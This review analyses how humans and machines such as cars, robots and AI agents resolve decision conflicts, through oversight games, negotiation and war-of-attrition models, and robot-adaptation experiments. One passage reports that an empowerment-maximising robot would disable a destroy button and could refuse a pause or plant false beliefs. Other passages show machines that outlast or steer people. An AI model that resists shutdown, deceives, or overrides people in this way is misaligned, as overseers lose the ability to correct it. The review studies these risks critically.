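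Designers can't assume that better information for the human will always lead to more deference, because partial improvements can reduce it. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant should always wait when the human knows only the first digit of the version number. When the human knows the full number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking. The human can then infer from a request that the code is the other type, and a better-informed human can make more use of that inference. Garber and colleagues also show that adding a limited number of messages can make the best assistant defer less.

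These results assume that the human understands what it means when the machine asks. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) examines what happens when the human doesn't. For example, a warehouse robot is about to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its sensors show that a bracket is giving way, but the floor operator can't see this. The grab is worth +430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so the grab looks worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49 to her, and she would approve it.

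The robot in this model can go ahead or ask, but it can't cancel the grab itself. If the operator treats its question as routine, she will say yes, so the robot gains nothing by asking. It goes ahead and brings down the stack. If both know that the robot asks only when something is wrong, the question alone will make her stop the grab. If the robot asked before every grab, its question would not warn her. Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from the accidents, or the robot can ask even when it expects her to approve, so that she takes its next question seriously.

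A real robot could usually refuse the grab, but refusing can also keep the human from reaching their goal. Hornig (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, models an assistant that can override a human's instruction to prevent harm, and identifies "safety traps", in which the pair avoids harm indefinitely but never reaches the human's goal. For example, a guide dog that refused every crossing would keep its owner safe but could never take them across a road.

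### Asking again and committing in advance

The robots of Milli and colleagues try to work out what a particular person wants. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose a robot that doesn't try. Its objective is to preserve and increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach many different goals they might have. For one person, they define power as

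*I* = log₂ Σ *C*(*g*)²

where *C*(*g*) is the probability that the person will reach goal *g*, with a discount for delay. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but they favour 2.) Someone who can reach any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power. A goal that the person can reach only half the time counts a quarter as much as a certain one.

This objective gives the robot a reason to obey, because a person whose orders have no effect can reach fewer goals, and a reason to check, because people sometimes give the wrong order. Heitzig and Potham analyse a person who wants one of two actions and makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when ordering and when confirming. If the person fails to confirm, the process starts again. When each step of delay reduces the value of the outcome by 1%, the robot's best policy is to ask for one confirmation and then obey. This reduces the chance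 of carrying out the wrong action from 10% to about 1.2%. A second confirmation would reduce it to about 0.1%, but the loss from the extra delay would outweigh the gain in accuracy.

Asking once is like insisting for one round and then yielding. It works well against slips, but the calculation assumes each mistake is independent of the last. A driver who doesn't know about the truck ahead will confirm the wrong turn every time. The warehouse operator would also confirm the grab if the robot asked only "Are you sure?". A question that includes the reason ("The bracket is damaged. Continue?") deals with both slips and errors caused by missing information, provided the person has time to read it.

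Heitzig and Potham also prove that such a robot would make binding commitments about how it will respond to people's actions, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. The proof assumes a perfectly rational person who is unsure how the robot will behave. The deadline default in Rothfuß's simulator could serve as such a commitment if drivers know it. A driver who knows that the car will yield to them at the junction can listen to its proposal without worrying about losing the decision. But a car bound by this rule must yield even when it has just detected something the driver can't see.

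The same objective can also lead the robot to resist people. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis, it would usually let people pause it but disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would end its help permanently. Disabling the button conflicts with Rothfuß's condition that people must always be able to switch the machine off. Heitzig and Potham also warn that the robot might give people false beliefs about one another if doing so helped people reach more goals.

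So far, Heitzig and Potham have analysed only simplified situations and have run no trials. Their robot doesn't need to know anyone's goals, but it needs an accurate model of how people pursue goals and how much its help is worth to them. The robot disables its pause button when it calculates that people would lose too much power without its help, so a robot that overestimated its usefulness could refuse to be paused.

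## Negotiation and game models: how long to hold out before conceding

The previous section covered orders from a person to a machine, but in many decision conflicts neither side gives orders. The driver taps "straight on", the car proposes left, and each has to decide how long to keep to its choice. If each side holds out in proportion to what it could lose, the one with less to lose gives way first. This would settle conflicts like the one over the truck and the van in the first section.

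Rothfuß developed two mathematical models of this process, one from negotiation theory and one from game theory. An earlier robotics paper, *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019), describes a system in which a human operator and the robot's software can each take control from the other, and suggests that they negotiate instead. The operator might then refuse to hand over control in the middle of a manoeuvre, and the software might insist on a handover in a critical situation.

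### What both models assume

A person and a machine choose from a short list of options. Rothfuß suggests a limit of about four, because people can focus on only about four things at once. Both sides know the list, but neither knows how much the other values each option. Either can make an offer at any moment. A deadline or some other pressure pushes them to agree. They have equal rights, and neither consistently makes better decisions than the other. Neither can withdraw an offer, so each can only move towards agreement.

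The case for bargaining depends heavily on the human and the car having comparable ability. If the car were right in nearly every conflict, bargaining would waste time, and the expected-cost threshold from the second section would be a better guide.

The ban on withdrawing offers is harder to defend. If a car offers to go straight on and then detects a truck there, it cannot take the offer back. *A Concept for Human-Machine Negotiation in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems* (Rothfuß, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier model that allowed for a changing environment. Rothfuß later fixed the value of each option throughout a negotiation, because changing values make it difficult to guarantee an agreement.

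### Conceding on a timetable

In the negotiation model, each side gives every option a score, or utility, between 0 and 1. A route's score might be a weighted sum of the fuel and the time it saves. Each side opens with its favourite and then becomes less demanding as the deadline approaches. At time *t*, its target utility is

*u*ₜ(*t*) = *u*ₘₐₓ × [1 − (*t*/*T*)^(1/*ε*)]

where *u*ₘₐₓ is the score of its favourite, *T* is the deadline and *ε* is its concession rate. When the target falls to the score of another option, the side offers that option. It accepts any offer from its partner that is at least as good as its own current offer. With *ε* = 1 the target falls steadily. A smaller *ε* keeps the target high until shortly before the deadline, and a larger one makes it fall early.

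If there are only two options, offering the second one ends the conflict. Let *g* be the utility gap between the options, as a share of the favourite's score. The machine concedes once (*t*/*T*)^(1/*ε*) reaches *g*, which happens at *t* = *T* × *g*^*ε*. With four seconds to decide, it holds out for the following times:

| Concession rate | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.4 | Gap of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ε* = 2 | 0.04 s | 0.64 s | 2.56 s |
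| *ε* = 1 | 0.40 s | 1.60 s | 3.20 s |
| *ε* = 0.5 | 1.26 s | 2.53 s | 3.58 s |
| *ε* = 0.2 | 2.52 s | 3.33 s | 3.83 s |

If both sides have the same concession rate, the one with the smaller gap gives way first, which is the result we want. If the rates differ, the side with more to lose can give way first because it concedes faster. For example, a driver with a gap of 0.6 and a rate of 1 gives way after 2.4 seconds, while a car with a gap of only 0.4 but a rate of 0.5 holds out for 2.53 seconds.

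People tend to concede late. Rothfuß estimated their average rate at about 0.2 and proposed that value as the machine's starting point, so that its behaviour seems human. But a machine that concedes this late reveals little about how strongly it prefers its option. At a rate of 0.2, gaps of 0.4 and 0.8 lead to concessions only half a second apart, which a driver could easily fail to notice, compared with 1.6 seconds apart at a rate of 1.

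The formula also ignores how much is at stake, because it uses only the ratio of the two scores. A car that scores its options at 1 and 0.6 holds out as long as one that scores them at 0.05 and 0.03. Unless designers correct for this, the car will hold out as long over a trivial detour as over a serious one.

With three or more options, the timetable can produce a compromise. Suppose a driver scores straight on at 1, right at 0.8 and left at 0.2, while the car scores them at 0.3, 0.6 and 1. Both concede at a rate of 1 and have four seconds to decide. The driver offers to turn right after 0.8 seconds. After 1.6 seconds, the car's target falls to 0.6, its score for turning right, and they agree to turn right. A leader-follower design would have chosen straight on or left, both of which have a lower combined score.

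Rothfuß proves that two sides following this procedure always agree before the deadline, provided they never make new offers at the same moment. If both conceded at once, they would swap positions. A designer can secure agreement even with a person who doesn't follow the procedure by having the machine score even its worst option above 0. The machine will then offer every option before time runs out, including the one the person wants.

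### Estimating the partner's concession rate

A machine that could predict when the driver would concede could decide whether to wait. The driver's offers, and the time that passes without one, give some evidence of when that will be. Rothfuß's machine starts with a list of possible values for the driver's concession rate and preferences, treats them as equally likely, and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule. The driver's current offer has a likelihood of 1 under any combination of values that predicts it and 0 under the others.

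Suppose the car knows that the driver's gap is 0.4 and considers the four rates in the table. Its initial estimate is their average, 0.93. After one second without a concession, it can rule out a rate of 2, because a driver with that rate would have given way after 0.64 seconds. After two seconds, it can also rule out a rate of 1. The rates 0.5 and 0.2 remain equally likely, so the estimate is 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

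This all-or-nothing rule learns quickly, but one odd reaction can make it permanently exclude the true value. Rothfuß therefore returns some probability to the excluded values before each update, and found that redistributing 10% of the total probability worked well.

In reality the car doesn't know the driver's gap either, and it can't infer both the gap and the rate from one concession. A driver who gives way after 1.6 seconds may have a gap of 0.4 and a rate of 1, or a gap of 0.16 and a rate of 0.5, so the car can't tell a strong preference from a stubborn temperament. To distinguish them, it needs to observe several conflicts with different stakes and have a roughly correct model of what the driver cares about.

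The car then uses its estimate to choose its own concession rate. It predicts how the negotiation would end under each rate it could adopt, and picks the one that maximises

(utility of the final option) × *β*^(time to agreement)

where *β* is at most 1 and sets how much delay matters. With *β* = 0.8, each second reduces the value of the outcome by 20%. Suppose the car's favourite is worth 1 and its alternative 0.6. If it expects the driver to concede after 1.6 seconds, holding out is worth 0.70 and yielding at once is worth 0.60, so it should insist. If it expects the driver to hold out for 3.33 seconds, insisting is worth only 0.48, so it should yield.

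The car adjusts its rate only part of the way toward the one it calculates. The fraction is 1 − *σ*/*r*, or zero if that is negative, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the estimate and *r* is the risk the designer will accept. If *σ* is 0.15 and *r* is 0.3, the fraction is one half. Rothfuß recommends changing the rate slowly, for example only between negotiations, because the driver may be adapting too. The method risks rewarding stubbornness, because a driver who always holds out teaches the car to give way sooner, even when the car has the better route.

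### The war of attrition

Rothfuß's other model is the *war of attrition*, which comes from the biologist John Maynard Smith, who used it to study animals competing for a prize. Both sides bear a growing cost of disagreement, *c*(*t*), until one gives way. Each side's stake, *δ*, is how much better its preferred option is than the alternative. Neither side knows the other's stake, but both know the distribution of stakes, which has density *f* and cumulative distribution function *F*.

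Let *p* and *P* be the density and cumulative probability of the time at which the driver concedes. A car with stake *δ* that plans to concede at time *τ* can expect a payoff of

*J*(*τ*) = ∫₀^*τ* (*δ* − *c*(*s*)) *p*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*τ*)(1 − *P*(*τ*))

The integral covers the cases in which the driver gives way first, and the last term covers those in which the car does. Setting the derivative to zero gives

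*δ* × *p*(*τ*)/(1 − *P*(*τ*)) = *c*′(*τ*)

The fraction is the rate at which drivers who have held out this long are now conceding. The car should therefore keep waiting while its stake multiplied by that rate exceeds the loss from waiting a little longer.

To find when the driver concedes, suppose both sides use the same rule, so that anyone with stake *x* concedes at *τ*(*x*). Then *P*(*τ*(*x*)) = *F*(*x*) and *p*(*τ*(*x*))*τ*′(*x*) = *f*(*x*). Substituting these into the condition gives

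*c*′(*τ*(*δ*)) *τ*′(*δ*) = *δ* *f*(*δ*)/(1 − *F*(*δ*))

The left side is the derivative of *c*(*τ*(*δ*)). Someone with no stake concedes at once, so integrating from zero gives the concession time:

*τ*(*δ*) = *c*⁻¹( ∫₀^*δ* *x* *f*(*x*)/(1 − *F*(*x*)) d*x* )

If the ratio *f*/(1 − *F*), called the hazard rate, equals *x* and the cost is *c*(*t*) = *t*, the integral is *δ*³/3. A side with a stake of 1 then holds out for 0.33 time units, and a side with a stake of 2 holds out for 2.67, eight times as long. Because a larger stake means a longer wait, the side with the larger stake always wins.

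A side with a stake of 2 is thus prepared to lose 2.67 by waiting, more than it can win. The formula is still correct, because the side can't recover what it has already lost, so at each moment only the next bit of waiting matters.

The designer has to choose the cost function. Rothfuß suggests a cost that rises with the square of time, which roughly matched how people conceded, and reaches about the size of the largest possible stake by the deadline. The car also needs an estimate of how drivers' stakes vary. It can start with a uniform distribution or the distribution of its own stakes, then infer a stake from each concession it observes by running the formula backwards. In the example with linear costs, if a time unit is a second, a concession after 0.33 seconds implies a stake of 1. If the driver takes an extra second to press the button, the inferred stake rises to 1.59.

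### Is the fight worth its cost?

Letting the side with the larger stake win is efficient only if finding out which side that is doesn't use up the gain. In the example, the average stake is 1.25 and the larger of two stakes averages 1.62, so bargaining gains the pair 0.37 over always letting the driver decide, before counting the cost of holding out. *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation* (Sorokin and Winter, 2026) notes that in a war of attrition with linear costs, the two sides' combined cost equals the smaller stake on average, which here is 0.89. Even if we ignore the car's half, because its cost of disagreement is only a number in its software, the driver's half is 0.44. That is more than the gain, so this pair would do better if the car always yielded at once.

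Increasing the penalty for each second of disagreement doesn't help. If the penalty per second doubles, both sides concede in half the time and incur the same total penalty. Bargaining works better if most disputes matter a lot to one side and hardly at all to the other, because these disputes end almost immediately. If both sides' penalties count, bargaining beats a fixed leader only if the smaller of the two sides' stakes is, on average, less than half the average stake.

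A nearby deadline also limits the waste from disagreement. If a driver and the machine disagree for a few seconds before a junction, the delay may matter very little to the driver, and the disagreement can't continue past the turn.

### Other ways to play the same game

Rothfuß shows that if both sides use this formula, neither can gain by changing its plan. Such a pair of plans is an *equilibrium*, and Rothfuß calls this one unique. But *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (Nalebuff and Riley, 1985) had shown that the game with private information generally has a continuum of equilibria in which the two sides behave differently. *Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) confirms that this is typical and explains where the extra equilibria come from.

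In one equilibrium, with the same hazard rate and cost as before, the car holds out as long as a driver whose stake is one point higher. A car with a stake of 1 and a driver with a stake of 2 both hold out for 0.83 time units. Drivers with a stake of 1 or less, who make up 39% of the total, give way at once. A driver with a stake of 1.5 holds out for only 0.17 units, and so loses to a car with a stake of 1 despite having more at stake. Neither side can do better by changing its plan alone, because the driver is responding sensibly to a car that holds out longer, and the car to a driver who gives way sooner.

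The symmetric formula is therefore one convention among many. Sorokin and Winter select it by assuming that each side has the same tiny chance of being a type that never concedes. That assumption seems doubtful for a person and a machine, since a driver may think it quite likely that engineers programmed the car never to concede. Each side's expectations of the other may then decide who wins, regardless of who has more at stake. A manufacturer that wants the symmetric outcome would have to let drivers see that the car sometimes concedes.

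### Several options, one stage at a time

With more than two options, a concession may not end the conflict, because the other side may not want the new offer. Rothfuß therefore divides the game into stages. A stage ends when one side makes a new offer, and with four options there can be at most three stages. The side that held out keeps to its plan, while the side that conceded moves to its next-best option and calculates a new waiting time, now knowing that its partner's stake is larger than the one it just gave up.

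Suppose the car must make two concessions of 1 point each. With the same hazard rate and cost as before, it makes the first after 0.33 time units. For the second, it replaces the hazard rate *x* with 1 + *x*, and the integral of *x*(1 + *x*) from 0 to 1 gives a further wait of 0.83. The second wait is longer because very large stakes are rare in this distribution, so a driver who has outlasted the car once probably won't hold out much longer.

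Rothfuß makes these calculations possible by assuming that each side treats the current stage as the last. One reason is that people rarely think many moves ahead. Another is that planning for every possible sequence of offers has no simple solution and becomes almost unmanageable with more than three options.

One of Rothfuß's examples shows how this short-sightedness can delay agreement without benefiting either side. The car scores four routes, A to D, at 4, 3, 1 and 0, and the driver scores them at 1, 0, 4 and 2. The car opens with A and the driver with C. The car then offers B, which the driver likes even less than A, and the driver offers D, which the car likes even less than C. Finally the car offers C, and they settle on the driver's opening choice. A car that planned ahead would have held on to A or accepted C, but it would have needed some idea of the driver's ranking.

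The assumption also limits Rothfuß's equilibrium result for several options. The plan is best for players who look one stage ahead, but a player who looks further may be able to exploit it.

### When time runs out

The two models treat deadlines differently. The negotiation model has the machine concede to guarantee agreement by the deadline. Rothfuß acknowledges that a driver who knows this can win every dispute by waiting, and also notes that the arrangement fits current legal requirements.

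In the war of attrition, both sides may still be holding out when the car reaches the junction. This is unlikely if the penalty for disagreement rises steeply just before the deadline, but it remains possible. The design therefore needs an explicit rule for whose choice applies if the two sides have not agreed by the deadline. Rothfuß argues that the human's choice has to prevail in decisions with serious consequences, for legal and ethical reasons, whereas the machine may have the last word on matters of comfort.

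Under either model, authority is no longer equal once the talks have failed. The person has more under the negotiation model, and Rothfuß expects the machine to have more under the war of attrition, because it may never concede. Rothfuß adds that the same problem arises between two people or two machines. That is a little too strong, since a coin toss at the deadline would give both sides an equal chance, though it would ignore everything the bargaining had revealed about who had more to lose.

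In another solution from negotiation theory, both sides agree beforehand on a "conflict deal" that applies if they can't reach agreement. Rothfuß rejects this as a general method because the machine doesn't know how the person values the outcomes. It could still work where a neutral action is available. A robot arm can often pause with little disruption, but a car that stops before a junction blocks the traffic behind it.

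The default also affects the bargaining before the deadline, because a side that does well if the talks fail has less reason to compromise. In *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024) give the example of someone who can make a friend one suggestion for dinner. Sushi is worth 0.9 to the person suggesting it, but the friend has only a 20% chance of accepting. Fast food is worth 0.3 and has a 90% chance. If failure means no dinner, fast food is the better suggestion, with an expected value of 0.27 against 0.18. If there is a meal worth 0.2 in the freezer, sushi is better, at 0.34 against 0.29.

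A driver who is sure to get their way at the deadline has the best possible fallback, but may still concede earlier because waiting takes some effort. If each second of disagreement lowers the driver's payoff by 0.05 and the deadline is four seconds away, a driver with a stake below 0.2 does better to accept the car's proposal at once, while drivers with more at stake will hold out. The car learns only whether the driver's stake is above or below 0.2, but that may be enough to settle many small disputes in its favour.

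There may be even less bargaining if both sides know each other's stakes. Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988) found in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information* that equilibria in which the sides choose their waiting times at random are most likely when there is no deadline or when the two sides are in identical positions. A deadline that favours one side removes both conditions. Such a deadline may therefore turn an equal-authority design back into a leader-follower design, at least for people who have learned how it works.

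These models assume that the human is there to bargain. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that, for today's AI agents, rules for transferring control must allow for whether a human is available and whether an action is reversible. In both of Rothfuß's models, silence counts as holding out. If an agent works for hours while its user is away, a default in the machine's favour would count the user's absence as consent, and a default in the user's favour wouldn't help much if the user hasn't stated a choice. It seems better to let such an agent take steps it can undo and make it wait before taking those it can't.

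### A machine that overrates its own stake

Both models take the machine's stake from its own software, so if the software gets the stake wrong, the machine insists for the wrong length of time. In the war of attrition the effect can be large. With the hazard rate *x* and linear cost used above, a car with a true stake of 1 should give way after 0.33 time units. If its software puts the stake at 2, it holds out for up to 2.67. It then outlasts 86% of drivers instead of 39%, and the additional drivers all have more at stake than the car really has.

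The error hurts both the car and the drivers. Averaged over all drivers, the car's payoff falls from 0.14 to −0.06, so it would do better to yield immediately every time. The drivers' average payoff falls much further, from 0.76 to −0.60, because they spend longer fighting and win less often.

Underrating the stake is a much safer mistake than overrating it. If a car with a true stake of 2 acts as if its stake were 1, its average payoff falls by 0.27, but the drivers' payoff rises by 1.35. In this example, designers who are unsure how much the car's choice matters should set the stake low.

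The concession time also depends on what the car assumes about drivers. If it assumes their stakes are spread uniformly between 0 and 1, one of the starting assumptions Rothfuß suggests, a car with stake *δ* concedes after −*δ* − ln(1 − *δ*) time units. That is 1.4 time units for a stake of 0.9 and 3.6 for a stake of 0.99. A car that sets its stake at exactly 1 never concedes, because it calculates that any driver will give way first. A small overestimate near the top of the range can therefore keep the car from ever conceding, unless the designer also sets a maximum waiting time.

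The negotiation model limits how long a mistaken car can hold out. Suppose the car's true gap is 0.2 but its software calculates 0.6. With a rate of 1 and four seconds to decide, the car concedes after 2.4 seconds instead of 0.8. A driver with the same rate and a gap of 0.4 concedes after 1.6 seconds and loses to a car that had half as much at stake. But a driver who is sure of being right can still win by holding out, and never has to wait more than four seconds.

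Better measurement of the stakes usually shortens conflicts. Sorokin and Winter study a variant in which both sides risk a disaster that would make them lose everything, instead of losing a steady amount as they hold out. If each side's benefit from winning is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and each knows only the average, they avoid disaster 29% of the time. If each knows its own benefit exactly, the figure rises to 53%, because a side that learns it has little to gain gives way early. Higher stakes usually lengthen conflicts and can leave both sides worse off. A small improvement in only one side's information still helps if the two sides start out equally well informed, but it can make disaster more likely if they don't. A person and a machine are rarely equally well informed, so a better sensor in the car won't necessarily lead to quicker agreement.

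In both of Rothfuß's models, the car's estimate of its own stake stays the same however long the driver persists. That is reasonable at the junction in the opening example, where the driver can't see the truck and so has no evidence about it, but less reasonable when the driver and the car are judging the same fact, such as whether a lane is clear. A driver who keeps insisting then provides evidence that the car's sensor may be wrong, just as an order provides evidence in the off-switch game. The car should keep lowering its estimate as the driver insists, and so concede earlier than it would under either model.

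## Models and trials of robots that adapt to stubborn or flexible people

A robot, like Rothfuß's negotiating car, can decide whether to hold out by estimating how likely the person is to give way. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) developed such a decision method in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*. In their example, a person and a robot carry a table out of a room. The task goes better if the robot faces the door, because its forward-facing sensor can then detect the way out. A person who doesn't know this may try to turn the table the other way, and the table doesn't move while the two push in opposite directions.

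The robot should insist if the person is willing to switch to its way of doing the task and yield if they are not. It can't tell in advance whether the person will switch, so it has to find out while they carry the table. The designers assume that the robot's way is better. Nikolaidis (2017) argues in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that robots with access to vast amounts of information should consider the quality of people's decisions and actively guide them.

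### A person with a short memory

The method relies on a simple model of the person, the *bounded-memory adaptation model*. A *mode* is a way of doing the task, here turning the table clockwise or anticlockwise. When the person and the robot are in different modes, the person switches to the robot's mode at the next step with probability *α* and otherwise keeps their own. The person's *adaptability*, *α*, ranges from 0 for someone who never switches to 1 for someone who always switches at the next step.

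The model assumes that people respond only to the last few steps. In a pilot study with 30 people, the researchers set this memory to one step. In 23% of cases the person and the robot kept changing direction at the same moment, like two pedestrians trying to pass each other. When a stubborn person returned to their original direction, they were moving the way the robot had pushed one step earlier, so the software classed them as adaptable and went on insisting. A memory of three steps described people's behaviour better, and the researchers used it in the main experiment.

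The robot's *belief* about the person is a probability for each of five values of *α*: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Suppose each probability starts at 0.2, so the chance that the person will switch is 50%. If the person refuses, the robot multiplies each probability by 1 − *α*, the chance of a refusal at that value, and rescales them to add up to 1. The probabilities become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the chance of a switch next time falls to 25%. A second refusal lowers it to 17%. If the person had switched the first time, the chance would have risen to 75%. The first clash doesn't count as a refusal, because the person hasn't yet seen what the robot is trying to do.

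### When insisting pays

Suppose the better goal is worth 20, the person's goal is worth 15, and one round of insisting costs 2. If the robot yields immediately, the pair earns 15. If it insists for one round and then goes along with whatever the person does, and the person switches with probability *p*, the pair can expect

20*p* + 15(1 − *p*) − 2 = 13 + 5*p*

This is more than 15 when *p* is above 0.4. In general, the threshold is the penalty for a round divided by the difference in value between the two goals.

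With the starting belief, *p* is 0.5, so the robot should insist. After one refusal, *p* is 0.25, so the robot should yield. If the penalty for a round were only 1, the threshold would be 0.2, and the robot would insist a second time before yielding.

In the full planning problem, the robot looks further ahead, because by insisting it also learns something about the person that it can use later. The problem is a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, in which the robot can observe some relevant facts, such as the angle of the table, but must infer others, such as *α*. A solver searches for the plan with the highest expected total reward. In a task with several stages, this plan may have the robot test the person when a disagreement would do little harm, for example in an open room before a narrow corridor. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that the robot may then disagree even with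 a person who is doing the right thing.

The researchers want the robot to keep people's trust, but the table-carrying calculation doesn't include trust. The robot yields only because the table is stuck and a later reward counts for less. The goal values of 20 and 15 come from *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), which reduces the reward by 10% for each step of delay. If that discount replaces the fixed penalty of 2, one round of insisting raises the expected reward when *p* is above one third.

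The threshold of 0.4 also holds only if the robot is always right. If it is right 80% of the time, and the two values are swapped when it is wrong, a switch gains 3 on average instead of 5. With a penalty of 2, the threshold then rises to 0.67. If the robot is right 70% of the time, insisting has no net benefit on average, however adaptable the person is.

### The table on a screen

Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016), in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, tested the method online with 69 people, none of whom met a physical robot. Participants clicked buttons to turn the table. If the robot pushed the same way, they saw a video of the table turning. Otherwise, they read that they and the robot had tried to turn it in different directions. The researchers made the worse goal look closer to encourage people to choose it, and excluded anyone who initially preferred the robot's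 goal.

One group worked with a robot that always insisted, and everyone in it eventually switched because they couldn't finish the task any other way. A second group worked with the adaptive robot, and 57% of them finished at the robot's goal. A third group first swapped roles with the robot so that it could learn and follow their preference, and 26% of them finished at the robot's original goal. The difference between the second and third groups is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.036).

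Participants also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted (p = 0.048). This is weak evidence, because the result only just passes the usual cut-off of 0.05 and trust was one of three ratings on which the researchers expected a difference. The other two, satisfaction with performance and quality of collaboration, showed no significant difference. After a standard correction for three comparisons, the trust result would no longer be significant. Some participants' comments do fit the result, though. Some who resisted the insistent robot called it "stubborn", while some who had the adaptive robot yield to them wrote that it "understood which way I wanted to go".

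### A physical arm and a price for disagreement

Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, ran a similar comparison with a physical robot arm. Their 51 participants used a joystick to guide the arm to one of two bottles. Only the software moves the arm, and it uses the joystick input only as a sign of what the person wants. A robot that maximised task performance alone would ignore the joystick, since the person can't block the arm's movement as they can block a table's.

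The researchers therefore added a penalty for each step in which the arm seemed to be heading for a bottle the person didn't want. The better bottle was worth 11, the other 10, and the penalty was up to 0.32 per step. By the one-step calculation above, insisting for one step at the full penalty is worthwhile if the chance that the person switches is above 0.32. The penalty represents lost trust, but the researchers chose its size rather than deriving it from measurements of trust. How much authority the person has depends on a few numbers the designer chooses. Without the penalty, the arm would always go to its own bottle. If the software instead assumed that nobody ever switches and valued both bottles equally, the arm would always obey.

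Of the 16 people who worked with the adaptive arm, 9 guided it to its preferred bottle in the last of three trials, and 12 did so at least once. Only 2 of the 17 people with an obedient arm changed bottles at any point. The arm that always insisted earned the highest average reward, followed by the adaptive arm and then the obedient one. Trust in the adaptive arm averaged 3.94 out of 5, significantly higher than trust in the insistent arm (p = 0.010) but not significantly different from trust in the obedient arm.

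This is better evidence on trust than the online experiment gives, but the groups received different instructions. The researchers told participants using the adaptive and obedient arms that the robot "has a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. They describe no such warning for the group with the insistent arm. People who expected the joystick to work may have thought this arm was broken, which could explain part of the difference in trust.

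The robot also didn't always yield to stubborn people as intended. In simulations, some users who would never switch bottles began by moving the arm forward, which suited either bottle. By the time the software had identified them as stubborn, the arm was close to the robot's chosen bottle, so it continued toward that one.

Neither experiment tested whether the robot was right. The researchers let each participant choose a bottle and then designated the other as better, although the two stood symmetrically on the table. An arm with a faulty sensor would presumably have persuaded just as many people. The performance figures therefore measure how often participants went along with the robot's choice, and higher figures are an improvement only if the robot's judgement is good enough to follow.

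### Patience that runs out

The bounded-memory model treats adaptability as fixed during a task. Mahmud, Li and Wang (2025), in *Mutual Adaptation in Human-Robot Co-Transportation with Human Preference Uncertainty*, assume instead that people become more stubborn as the robot keeps going against their wishes. In their model, a person and a robot carry an object through gaps between obstacles. Stubbornness at step *k* is

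*φ*(*k*) = *φ*(0) × exp(*g*(*k*)/*η*)

where *g* is the person's accumulated discomfort and *η* is their tolerance. The robot leads until *φ* exceeds 1, then follows the person for the rest of the task. If stubbornness starts at 0.5 and each step adds 1 to the discomfort, a sensitive person with an *η* of 5 takes over at the fourth step. A tolerant person with an *η* of 15 takes over at the eleventh.

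Twenty people helped set the model's parameters. They looked at pictures of the obstacles and estimated how likely they would be to take each route, then watched videos and said when they would stop following the robot. The researchers simulated everything else. They acknowledge that pictures and videos don't capture the physical side of carrying something together.

In one simulated layout, the person and the robot preferred different gaps. A sensitive person took over early and kept to their own gap. The robot led more tolerant people for longer, and by the time their patience ran out they were so far along its route that they preferred its gap too. This approach lowered the average penalty score for the trip by 22% compared with a robot that always followed the person. But the score used the robot's own weighting of distance and collision risk, so a robot that never yielded would score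 at least as well, provided that people kept following it.

### Measuring stubbornness by force

In *Reacting on human stubbornness in human-machine trajectory planning* (2024), Schneider, Straky and colleagues at Karlsruhe designed a controller for a robot that walks with a hospital patient. The two are in physical contact and negotiate the path itself, so they can make compromises that aren't possible at a road junction. The robot becomes more compliant when the person is stubborn and firmer when the person gives way. The researchers say this ensures that the two reach an agreement.

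The robot estimates stubbornness mainly from how hard the person pushes. It then decides how much to concede on a scale where its own preferred movement is worth 1 and the person's is worth 0. In the simulation, a patient wants to avoid a puddle and pushes sideways with a force of 3 newtons, then 4, then 5. Estimated stubbornness rises from about 0.33 to 0.5, and the value the robot demands falls from 1 to about 0.5. The robot and patient swerve about half a metre. When the pushing stops, the robot returns to its own plan within a second or two.

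A harder push may mean that the person wants a sharper turn or that they feel more strongly about a gentle one. Schneider and colleagues leave open whether the robot can infer both the desired turn and the strength of the preference from the same measurement. A frail patient who is desperate to avoid the puddle may also push less hard than a strong one who only slightly prefers to avoid it. The paper's formula also conflicts with the researchers' assumption that people become more stubborn as the robot departs further from what they want. For a given push, the formula gives a lower estimate of stubbornness as that departure grows.

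In *goal yielding*, a later idea from Karlsruhe and Aachen, the machine changes its goal as well as its movement. Varga, Ianniello and colleagues (2026), in *From Shared Control to Symbiosis*, simulate a person and a machine steering the same vehicle towards slightly different points. At each step, the machine's goal *r*ₐ moves towards the person's goal *r*ₕ:

new *r*ₐ = (1 − *λ*)*r*ₐ + *λr*ₕ

*λ* is meant to increase with the conflict between the two steering inputs. If the machine doesn't yield, the vehicle stops between the two goals while the person and the machine keep steering against each other. Yielding resolves the conflict by shifting the machine's goal to the person's.

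The equation guarantees this result, because the simulated person's goal never changes, the machine has exact information about it, and the machine's goal can only move towards it. How fast the machine yields also depends less on conflict than the researchers intend. As printed, their formula for the conflict index can't give a value below 0.5, although they report that the index falls to zero. With their settings, the machine would close between 33% and 55% of the remaining gap between its goal and the person's every second, even if there were hardly any conflict.

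In both simulations, the controllers respond as intended to inputs their designers chose, but simulations can't show how people would react, whether they would find the machine helpful, or whether they would learn to exploit it. Schneider and colleagues' simulated patient pushes on a fixed schedule, regardless of what the robot does, whereas a real patient might relax once the robot started to turn, or push harder because it turned too slowly. Schneider and colleagues say a study to validate their models is pending, and Varga and colleagues leave experiments with people to future work.

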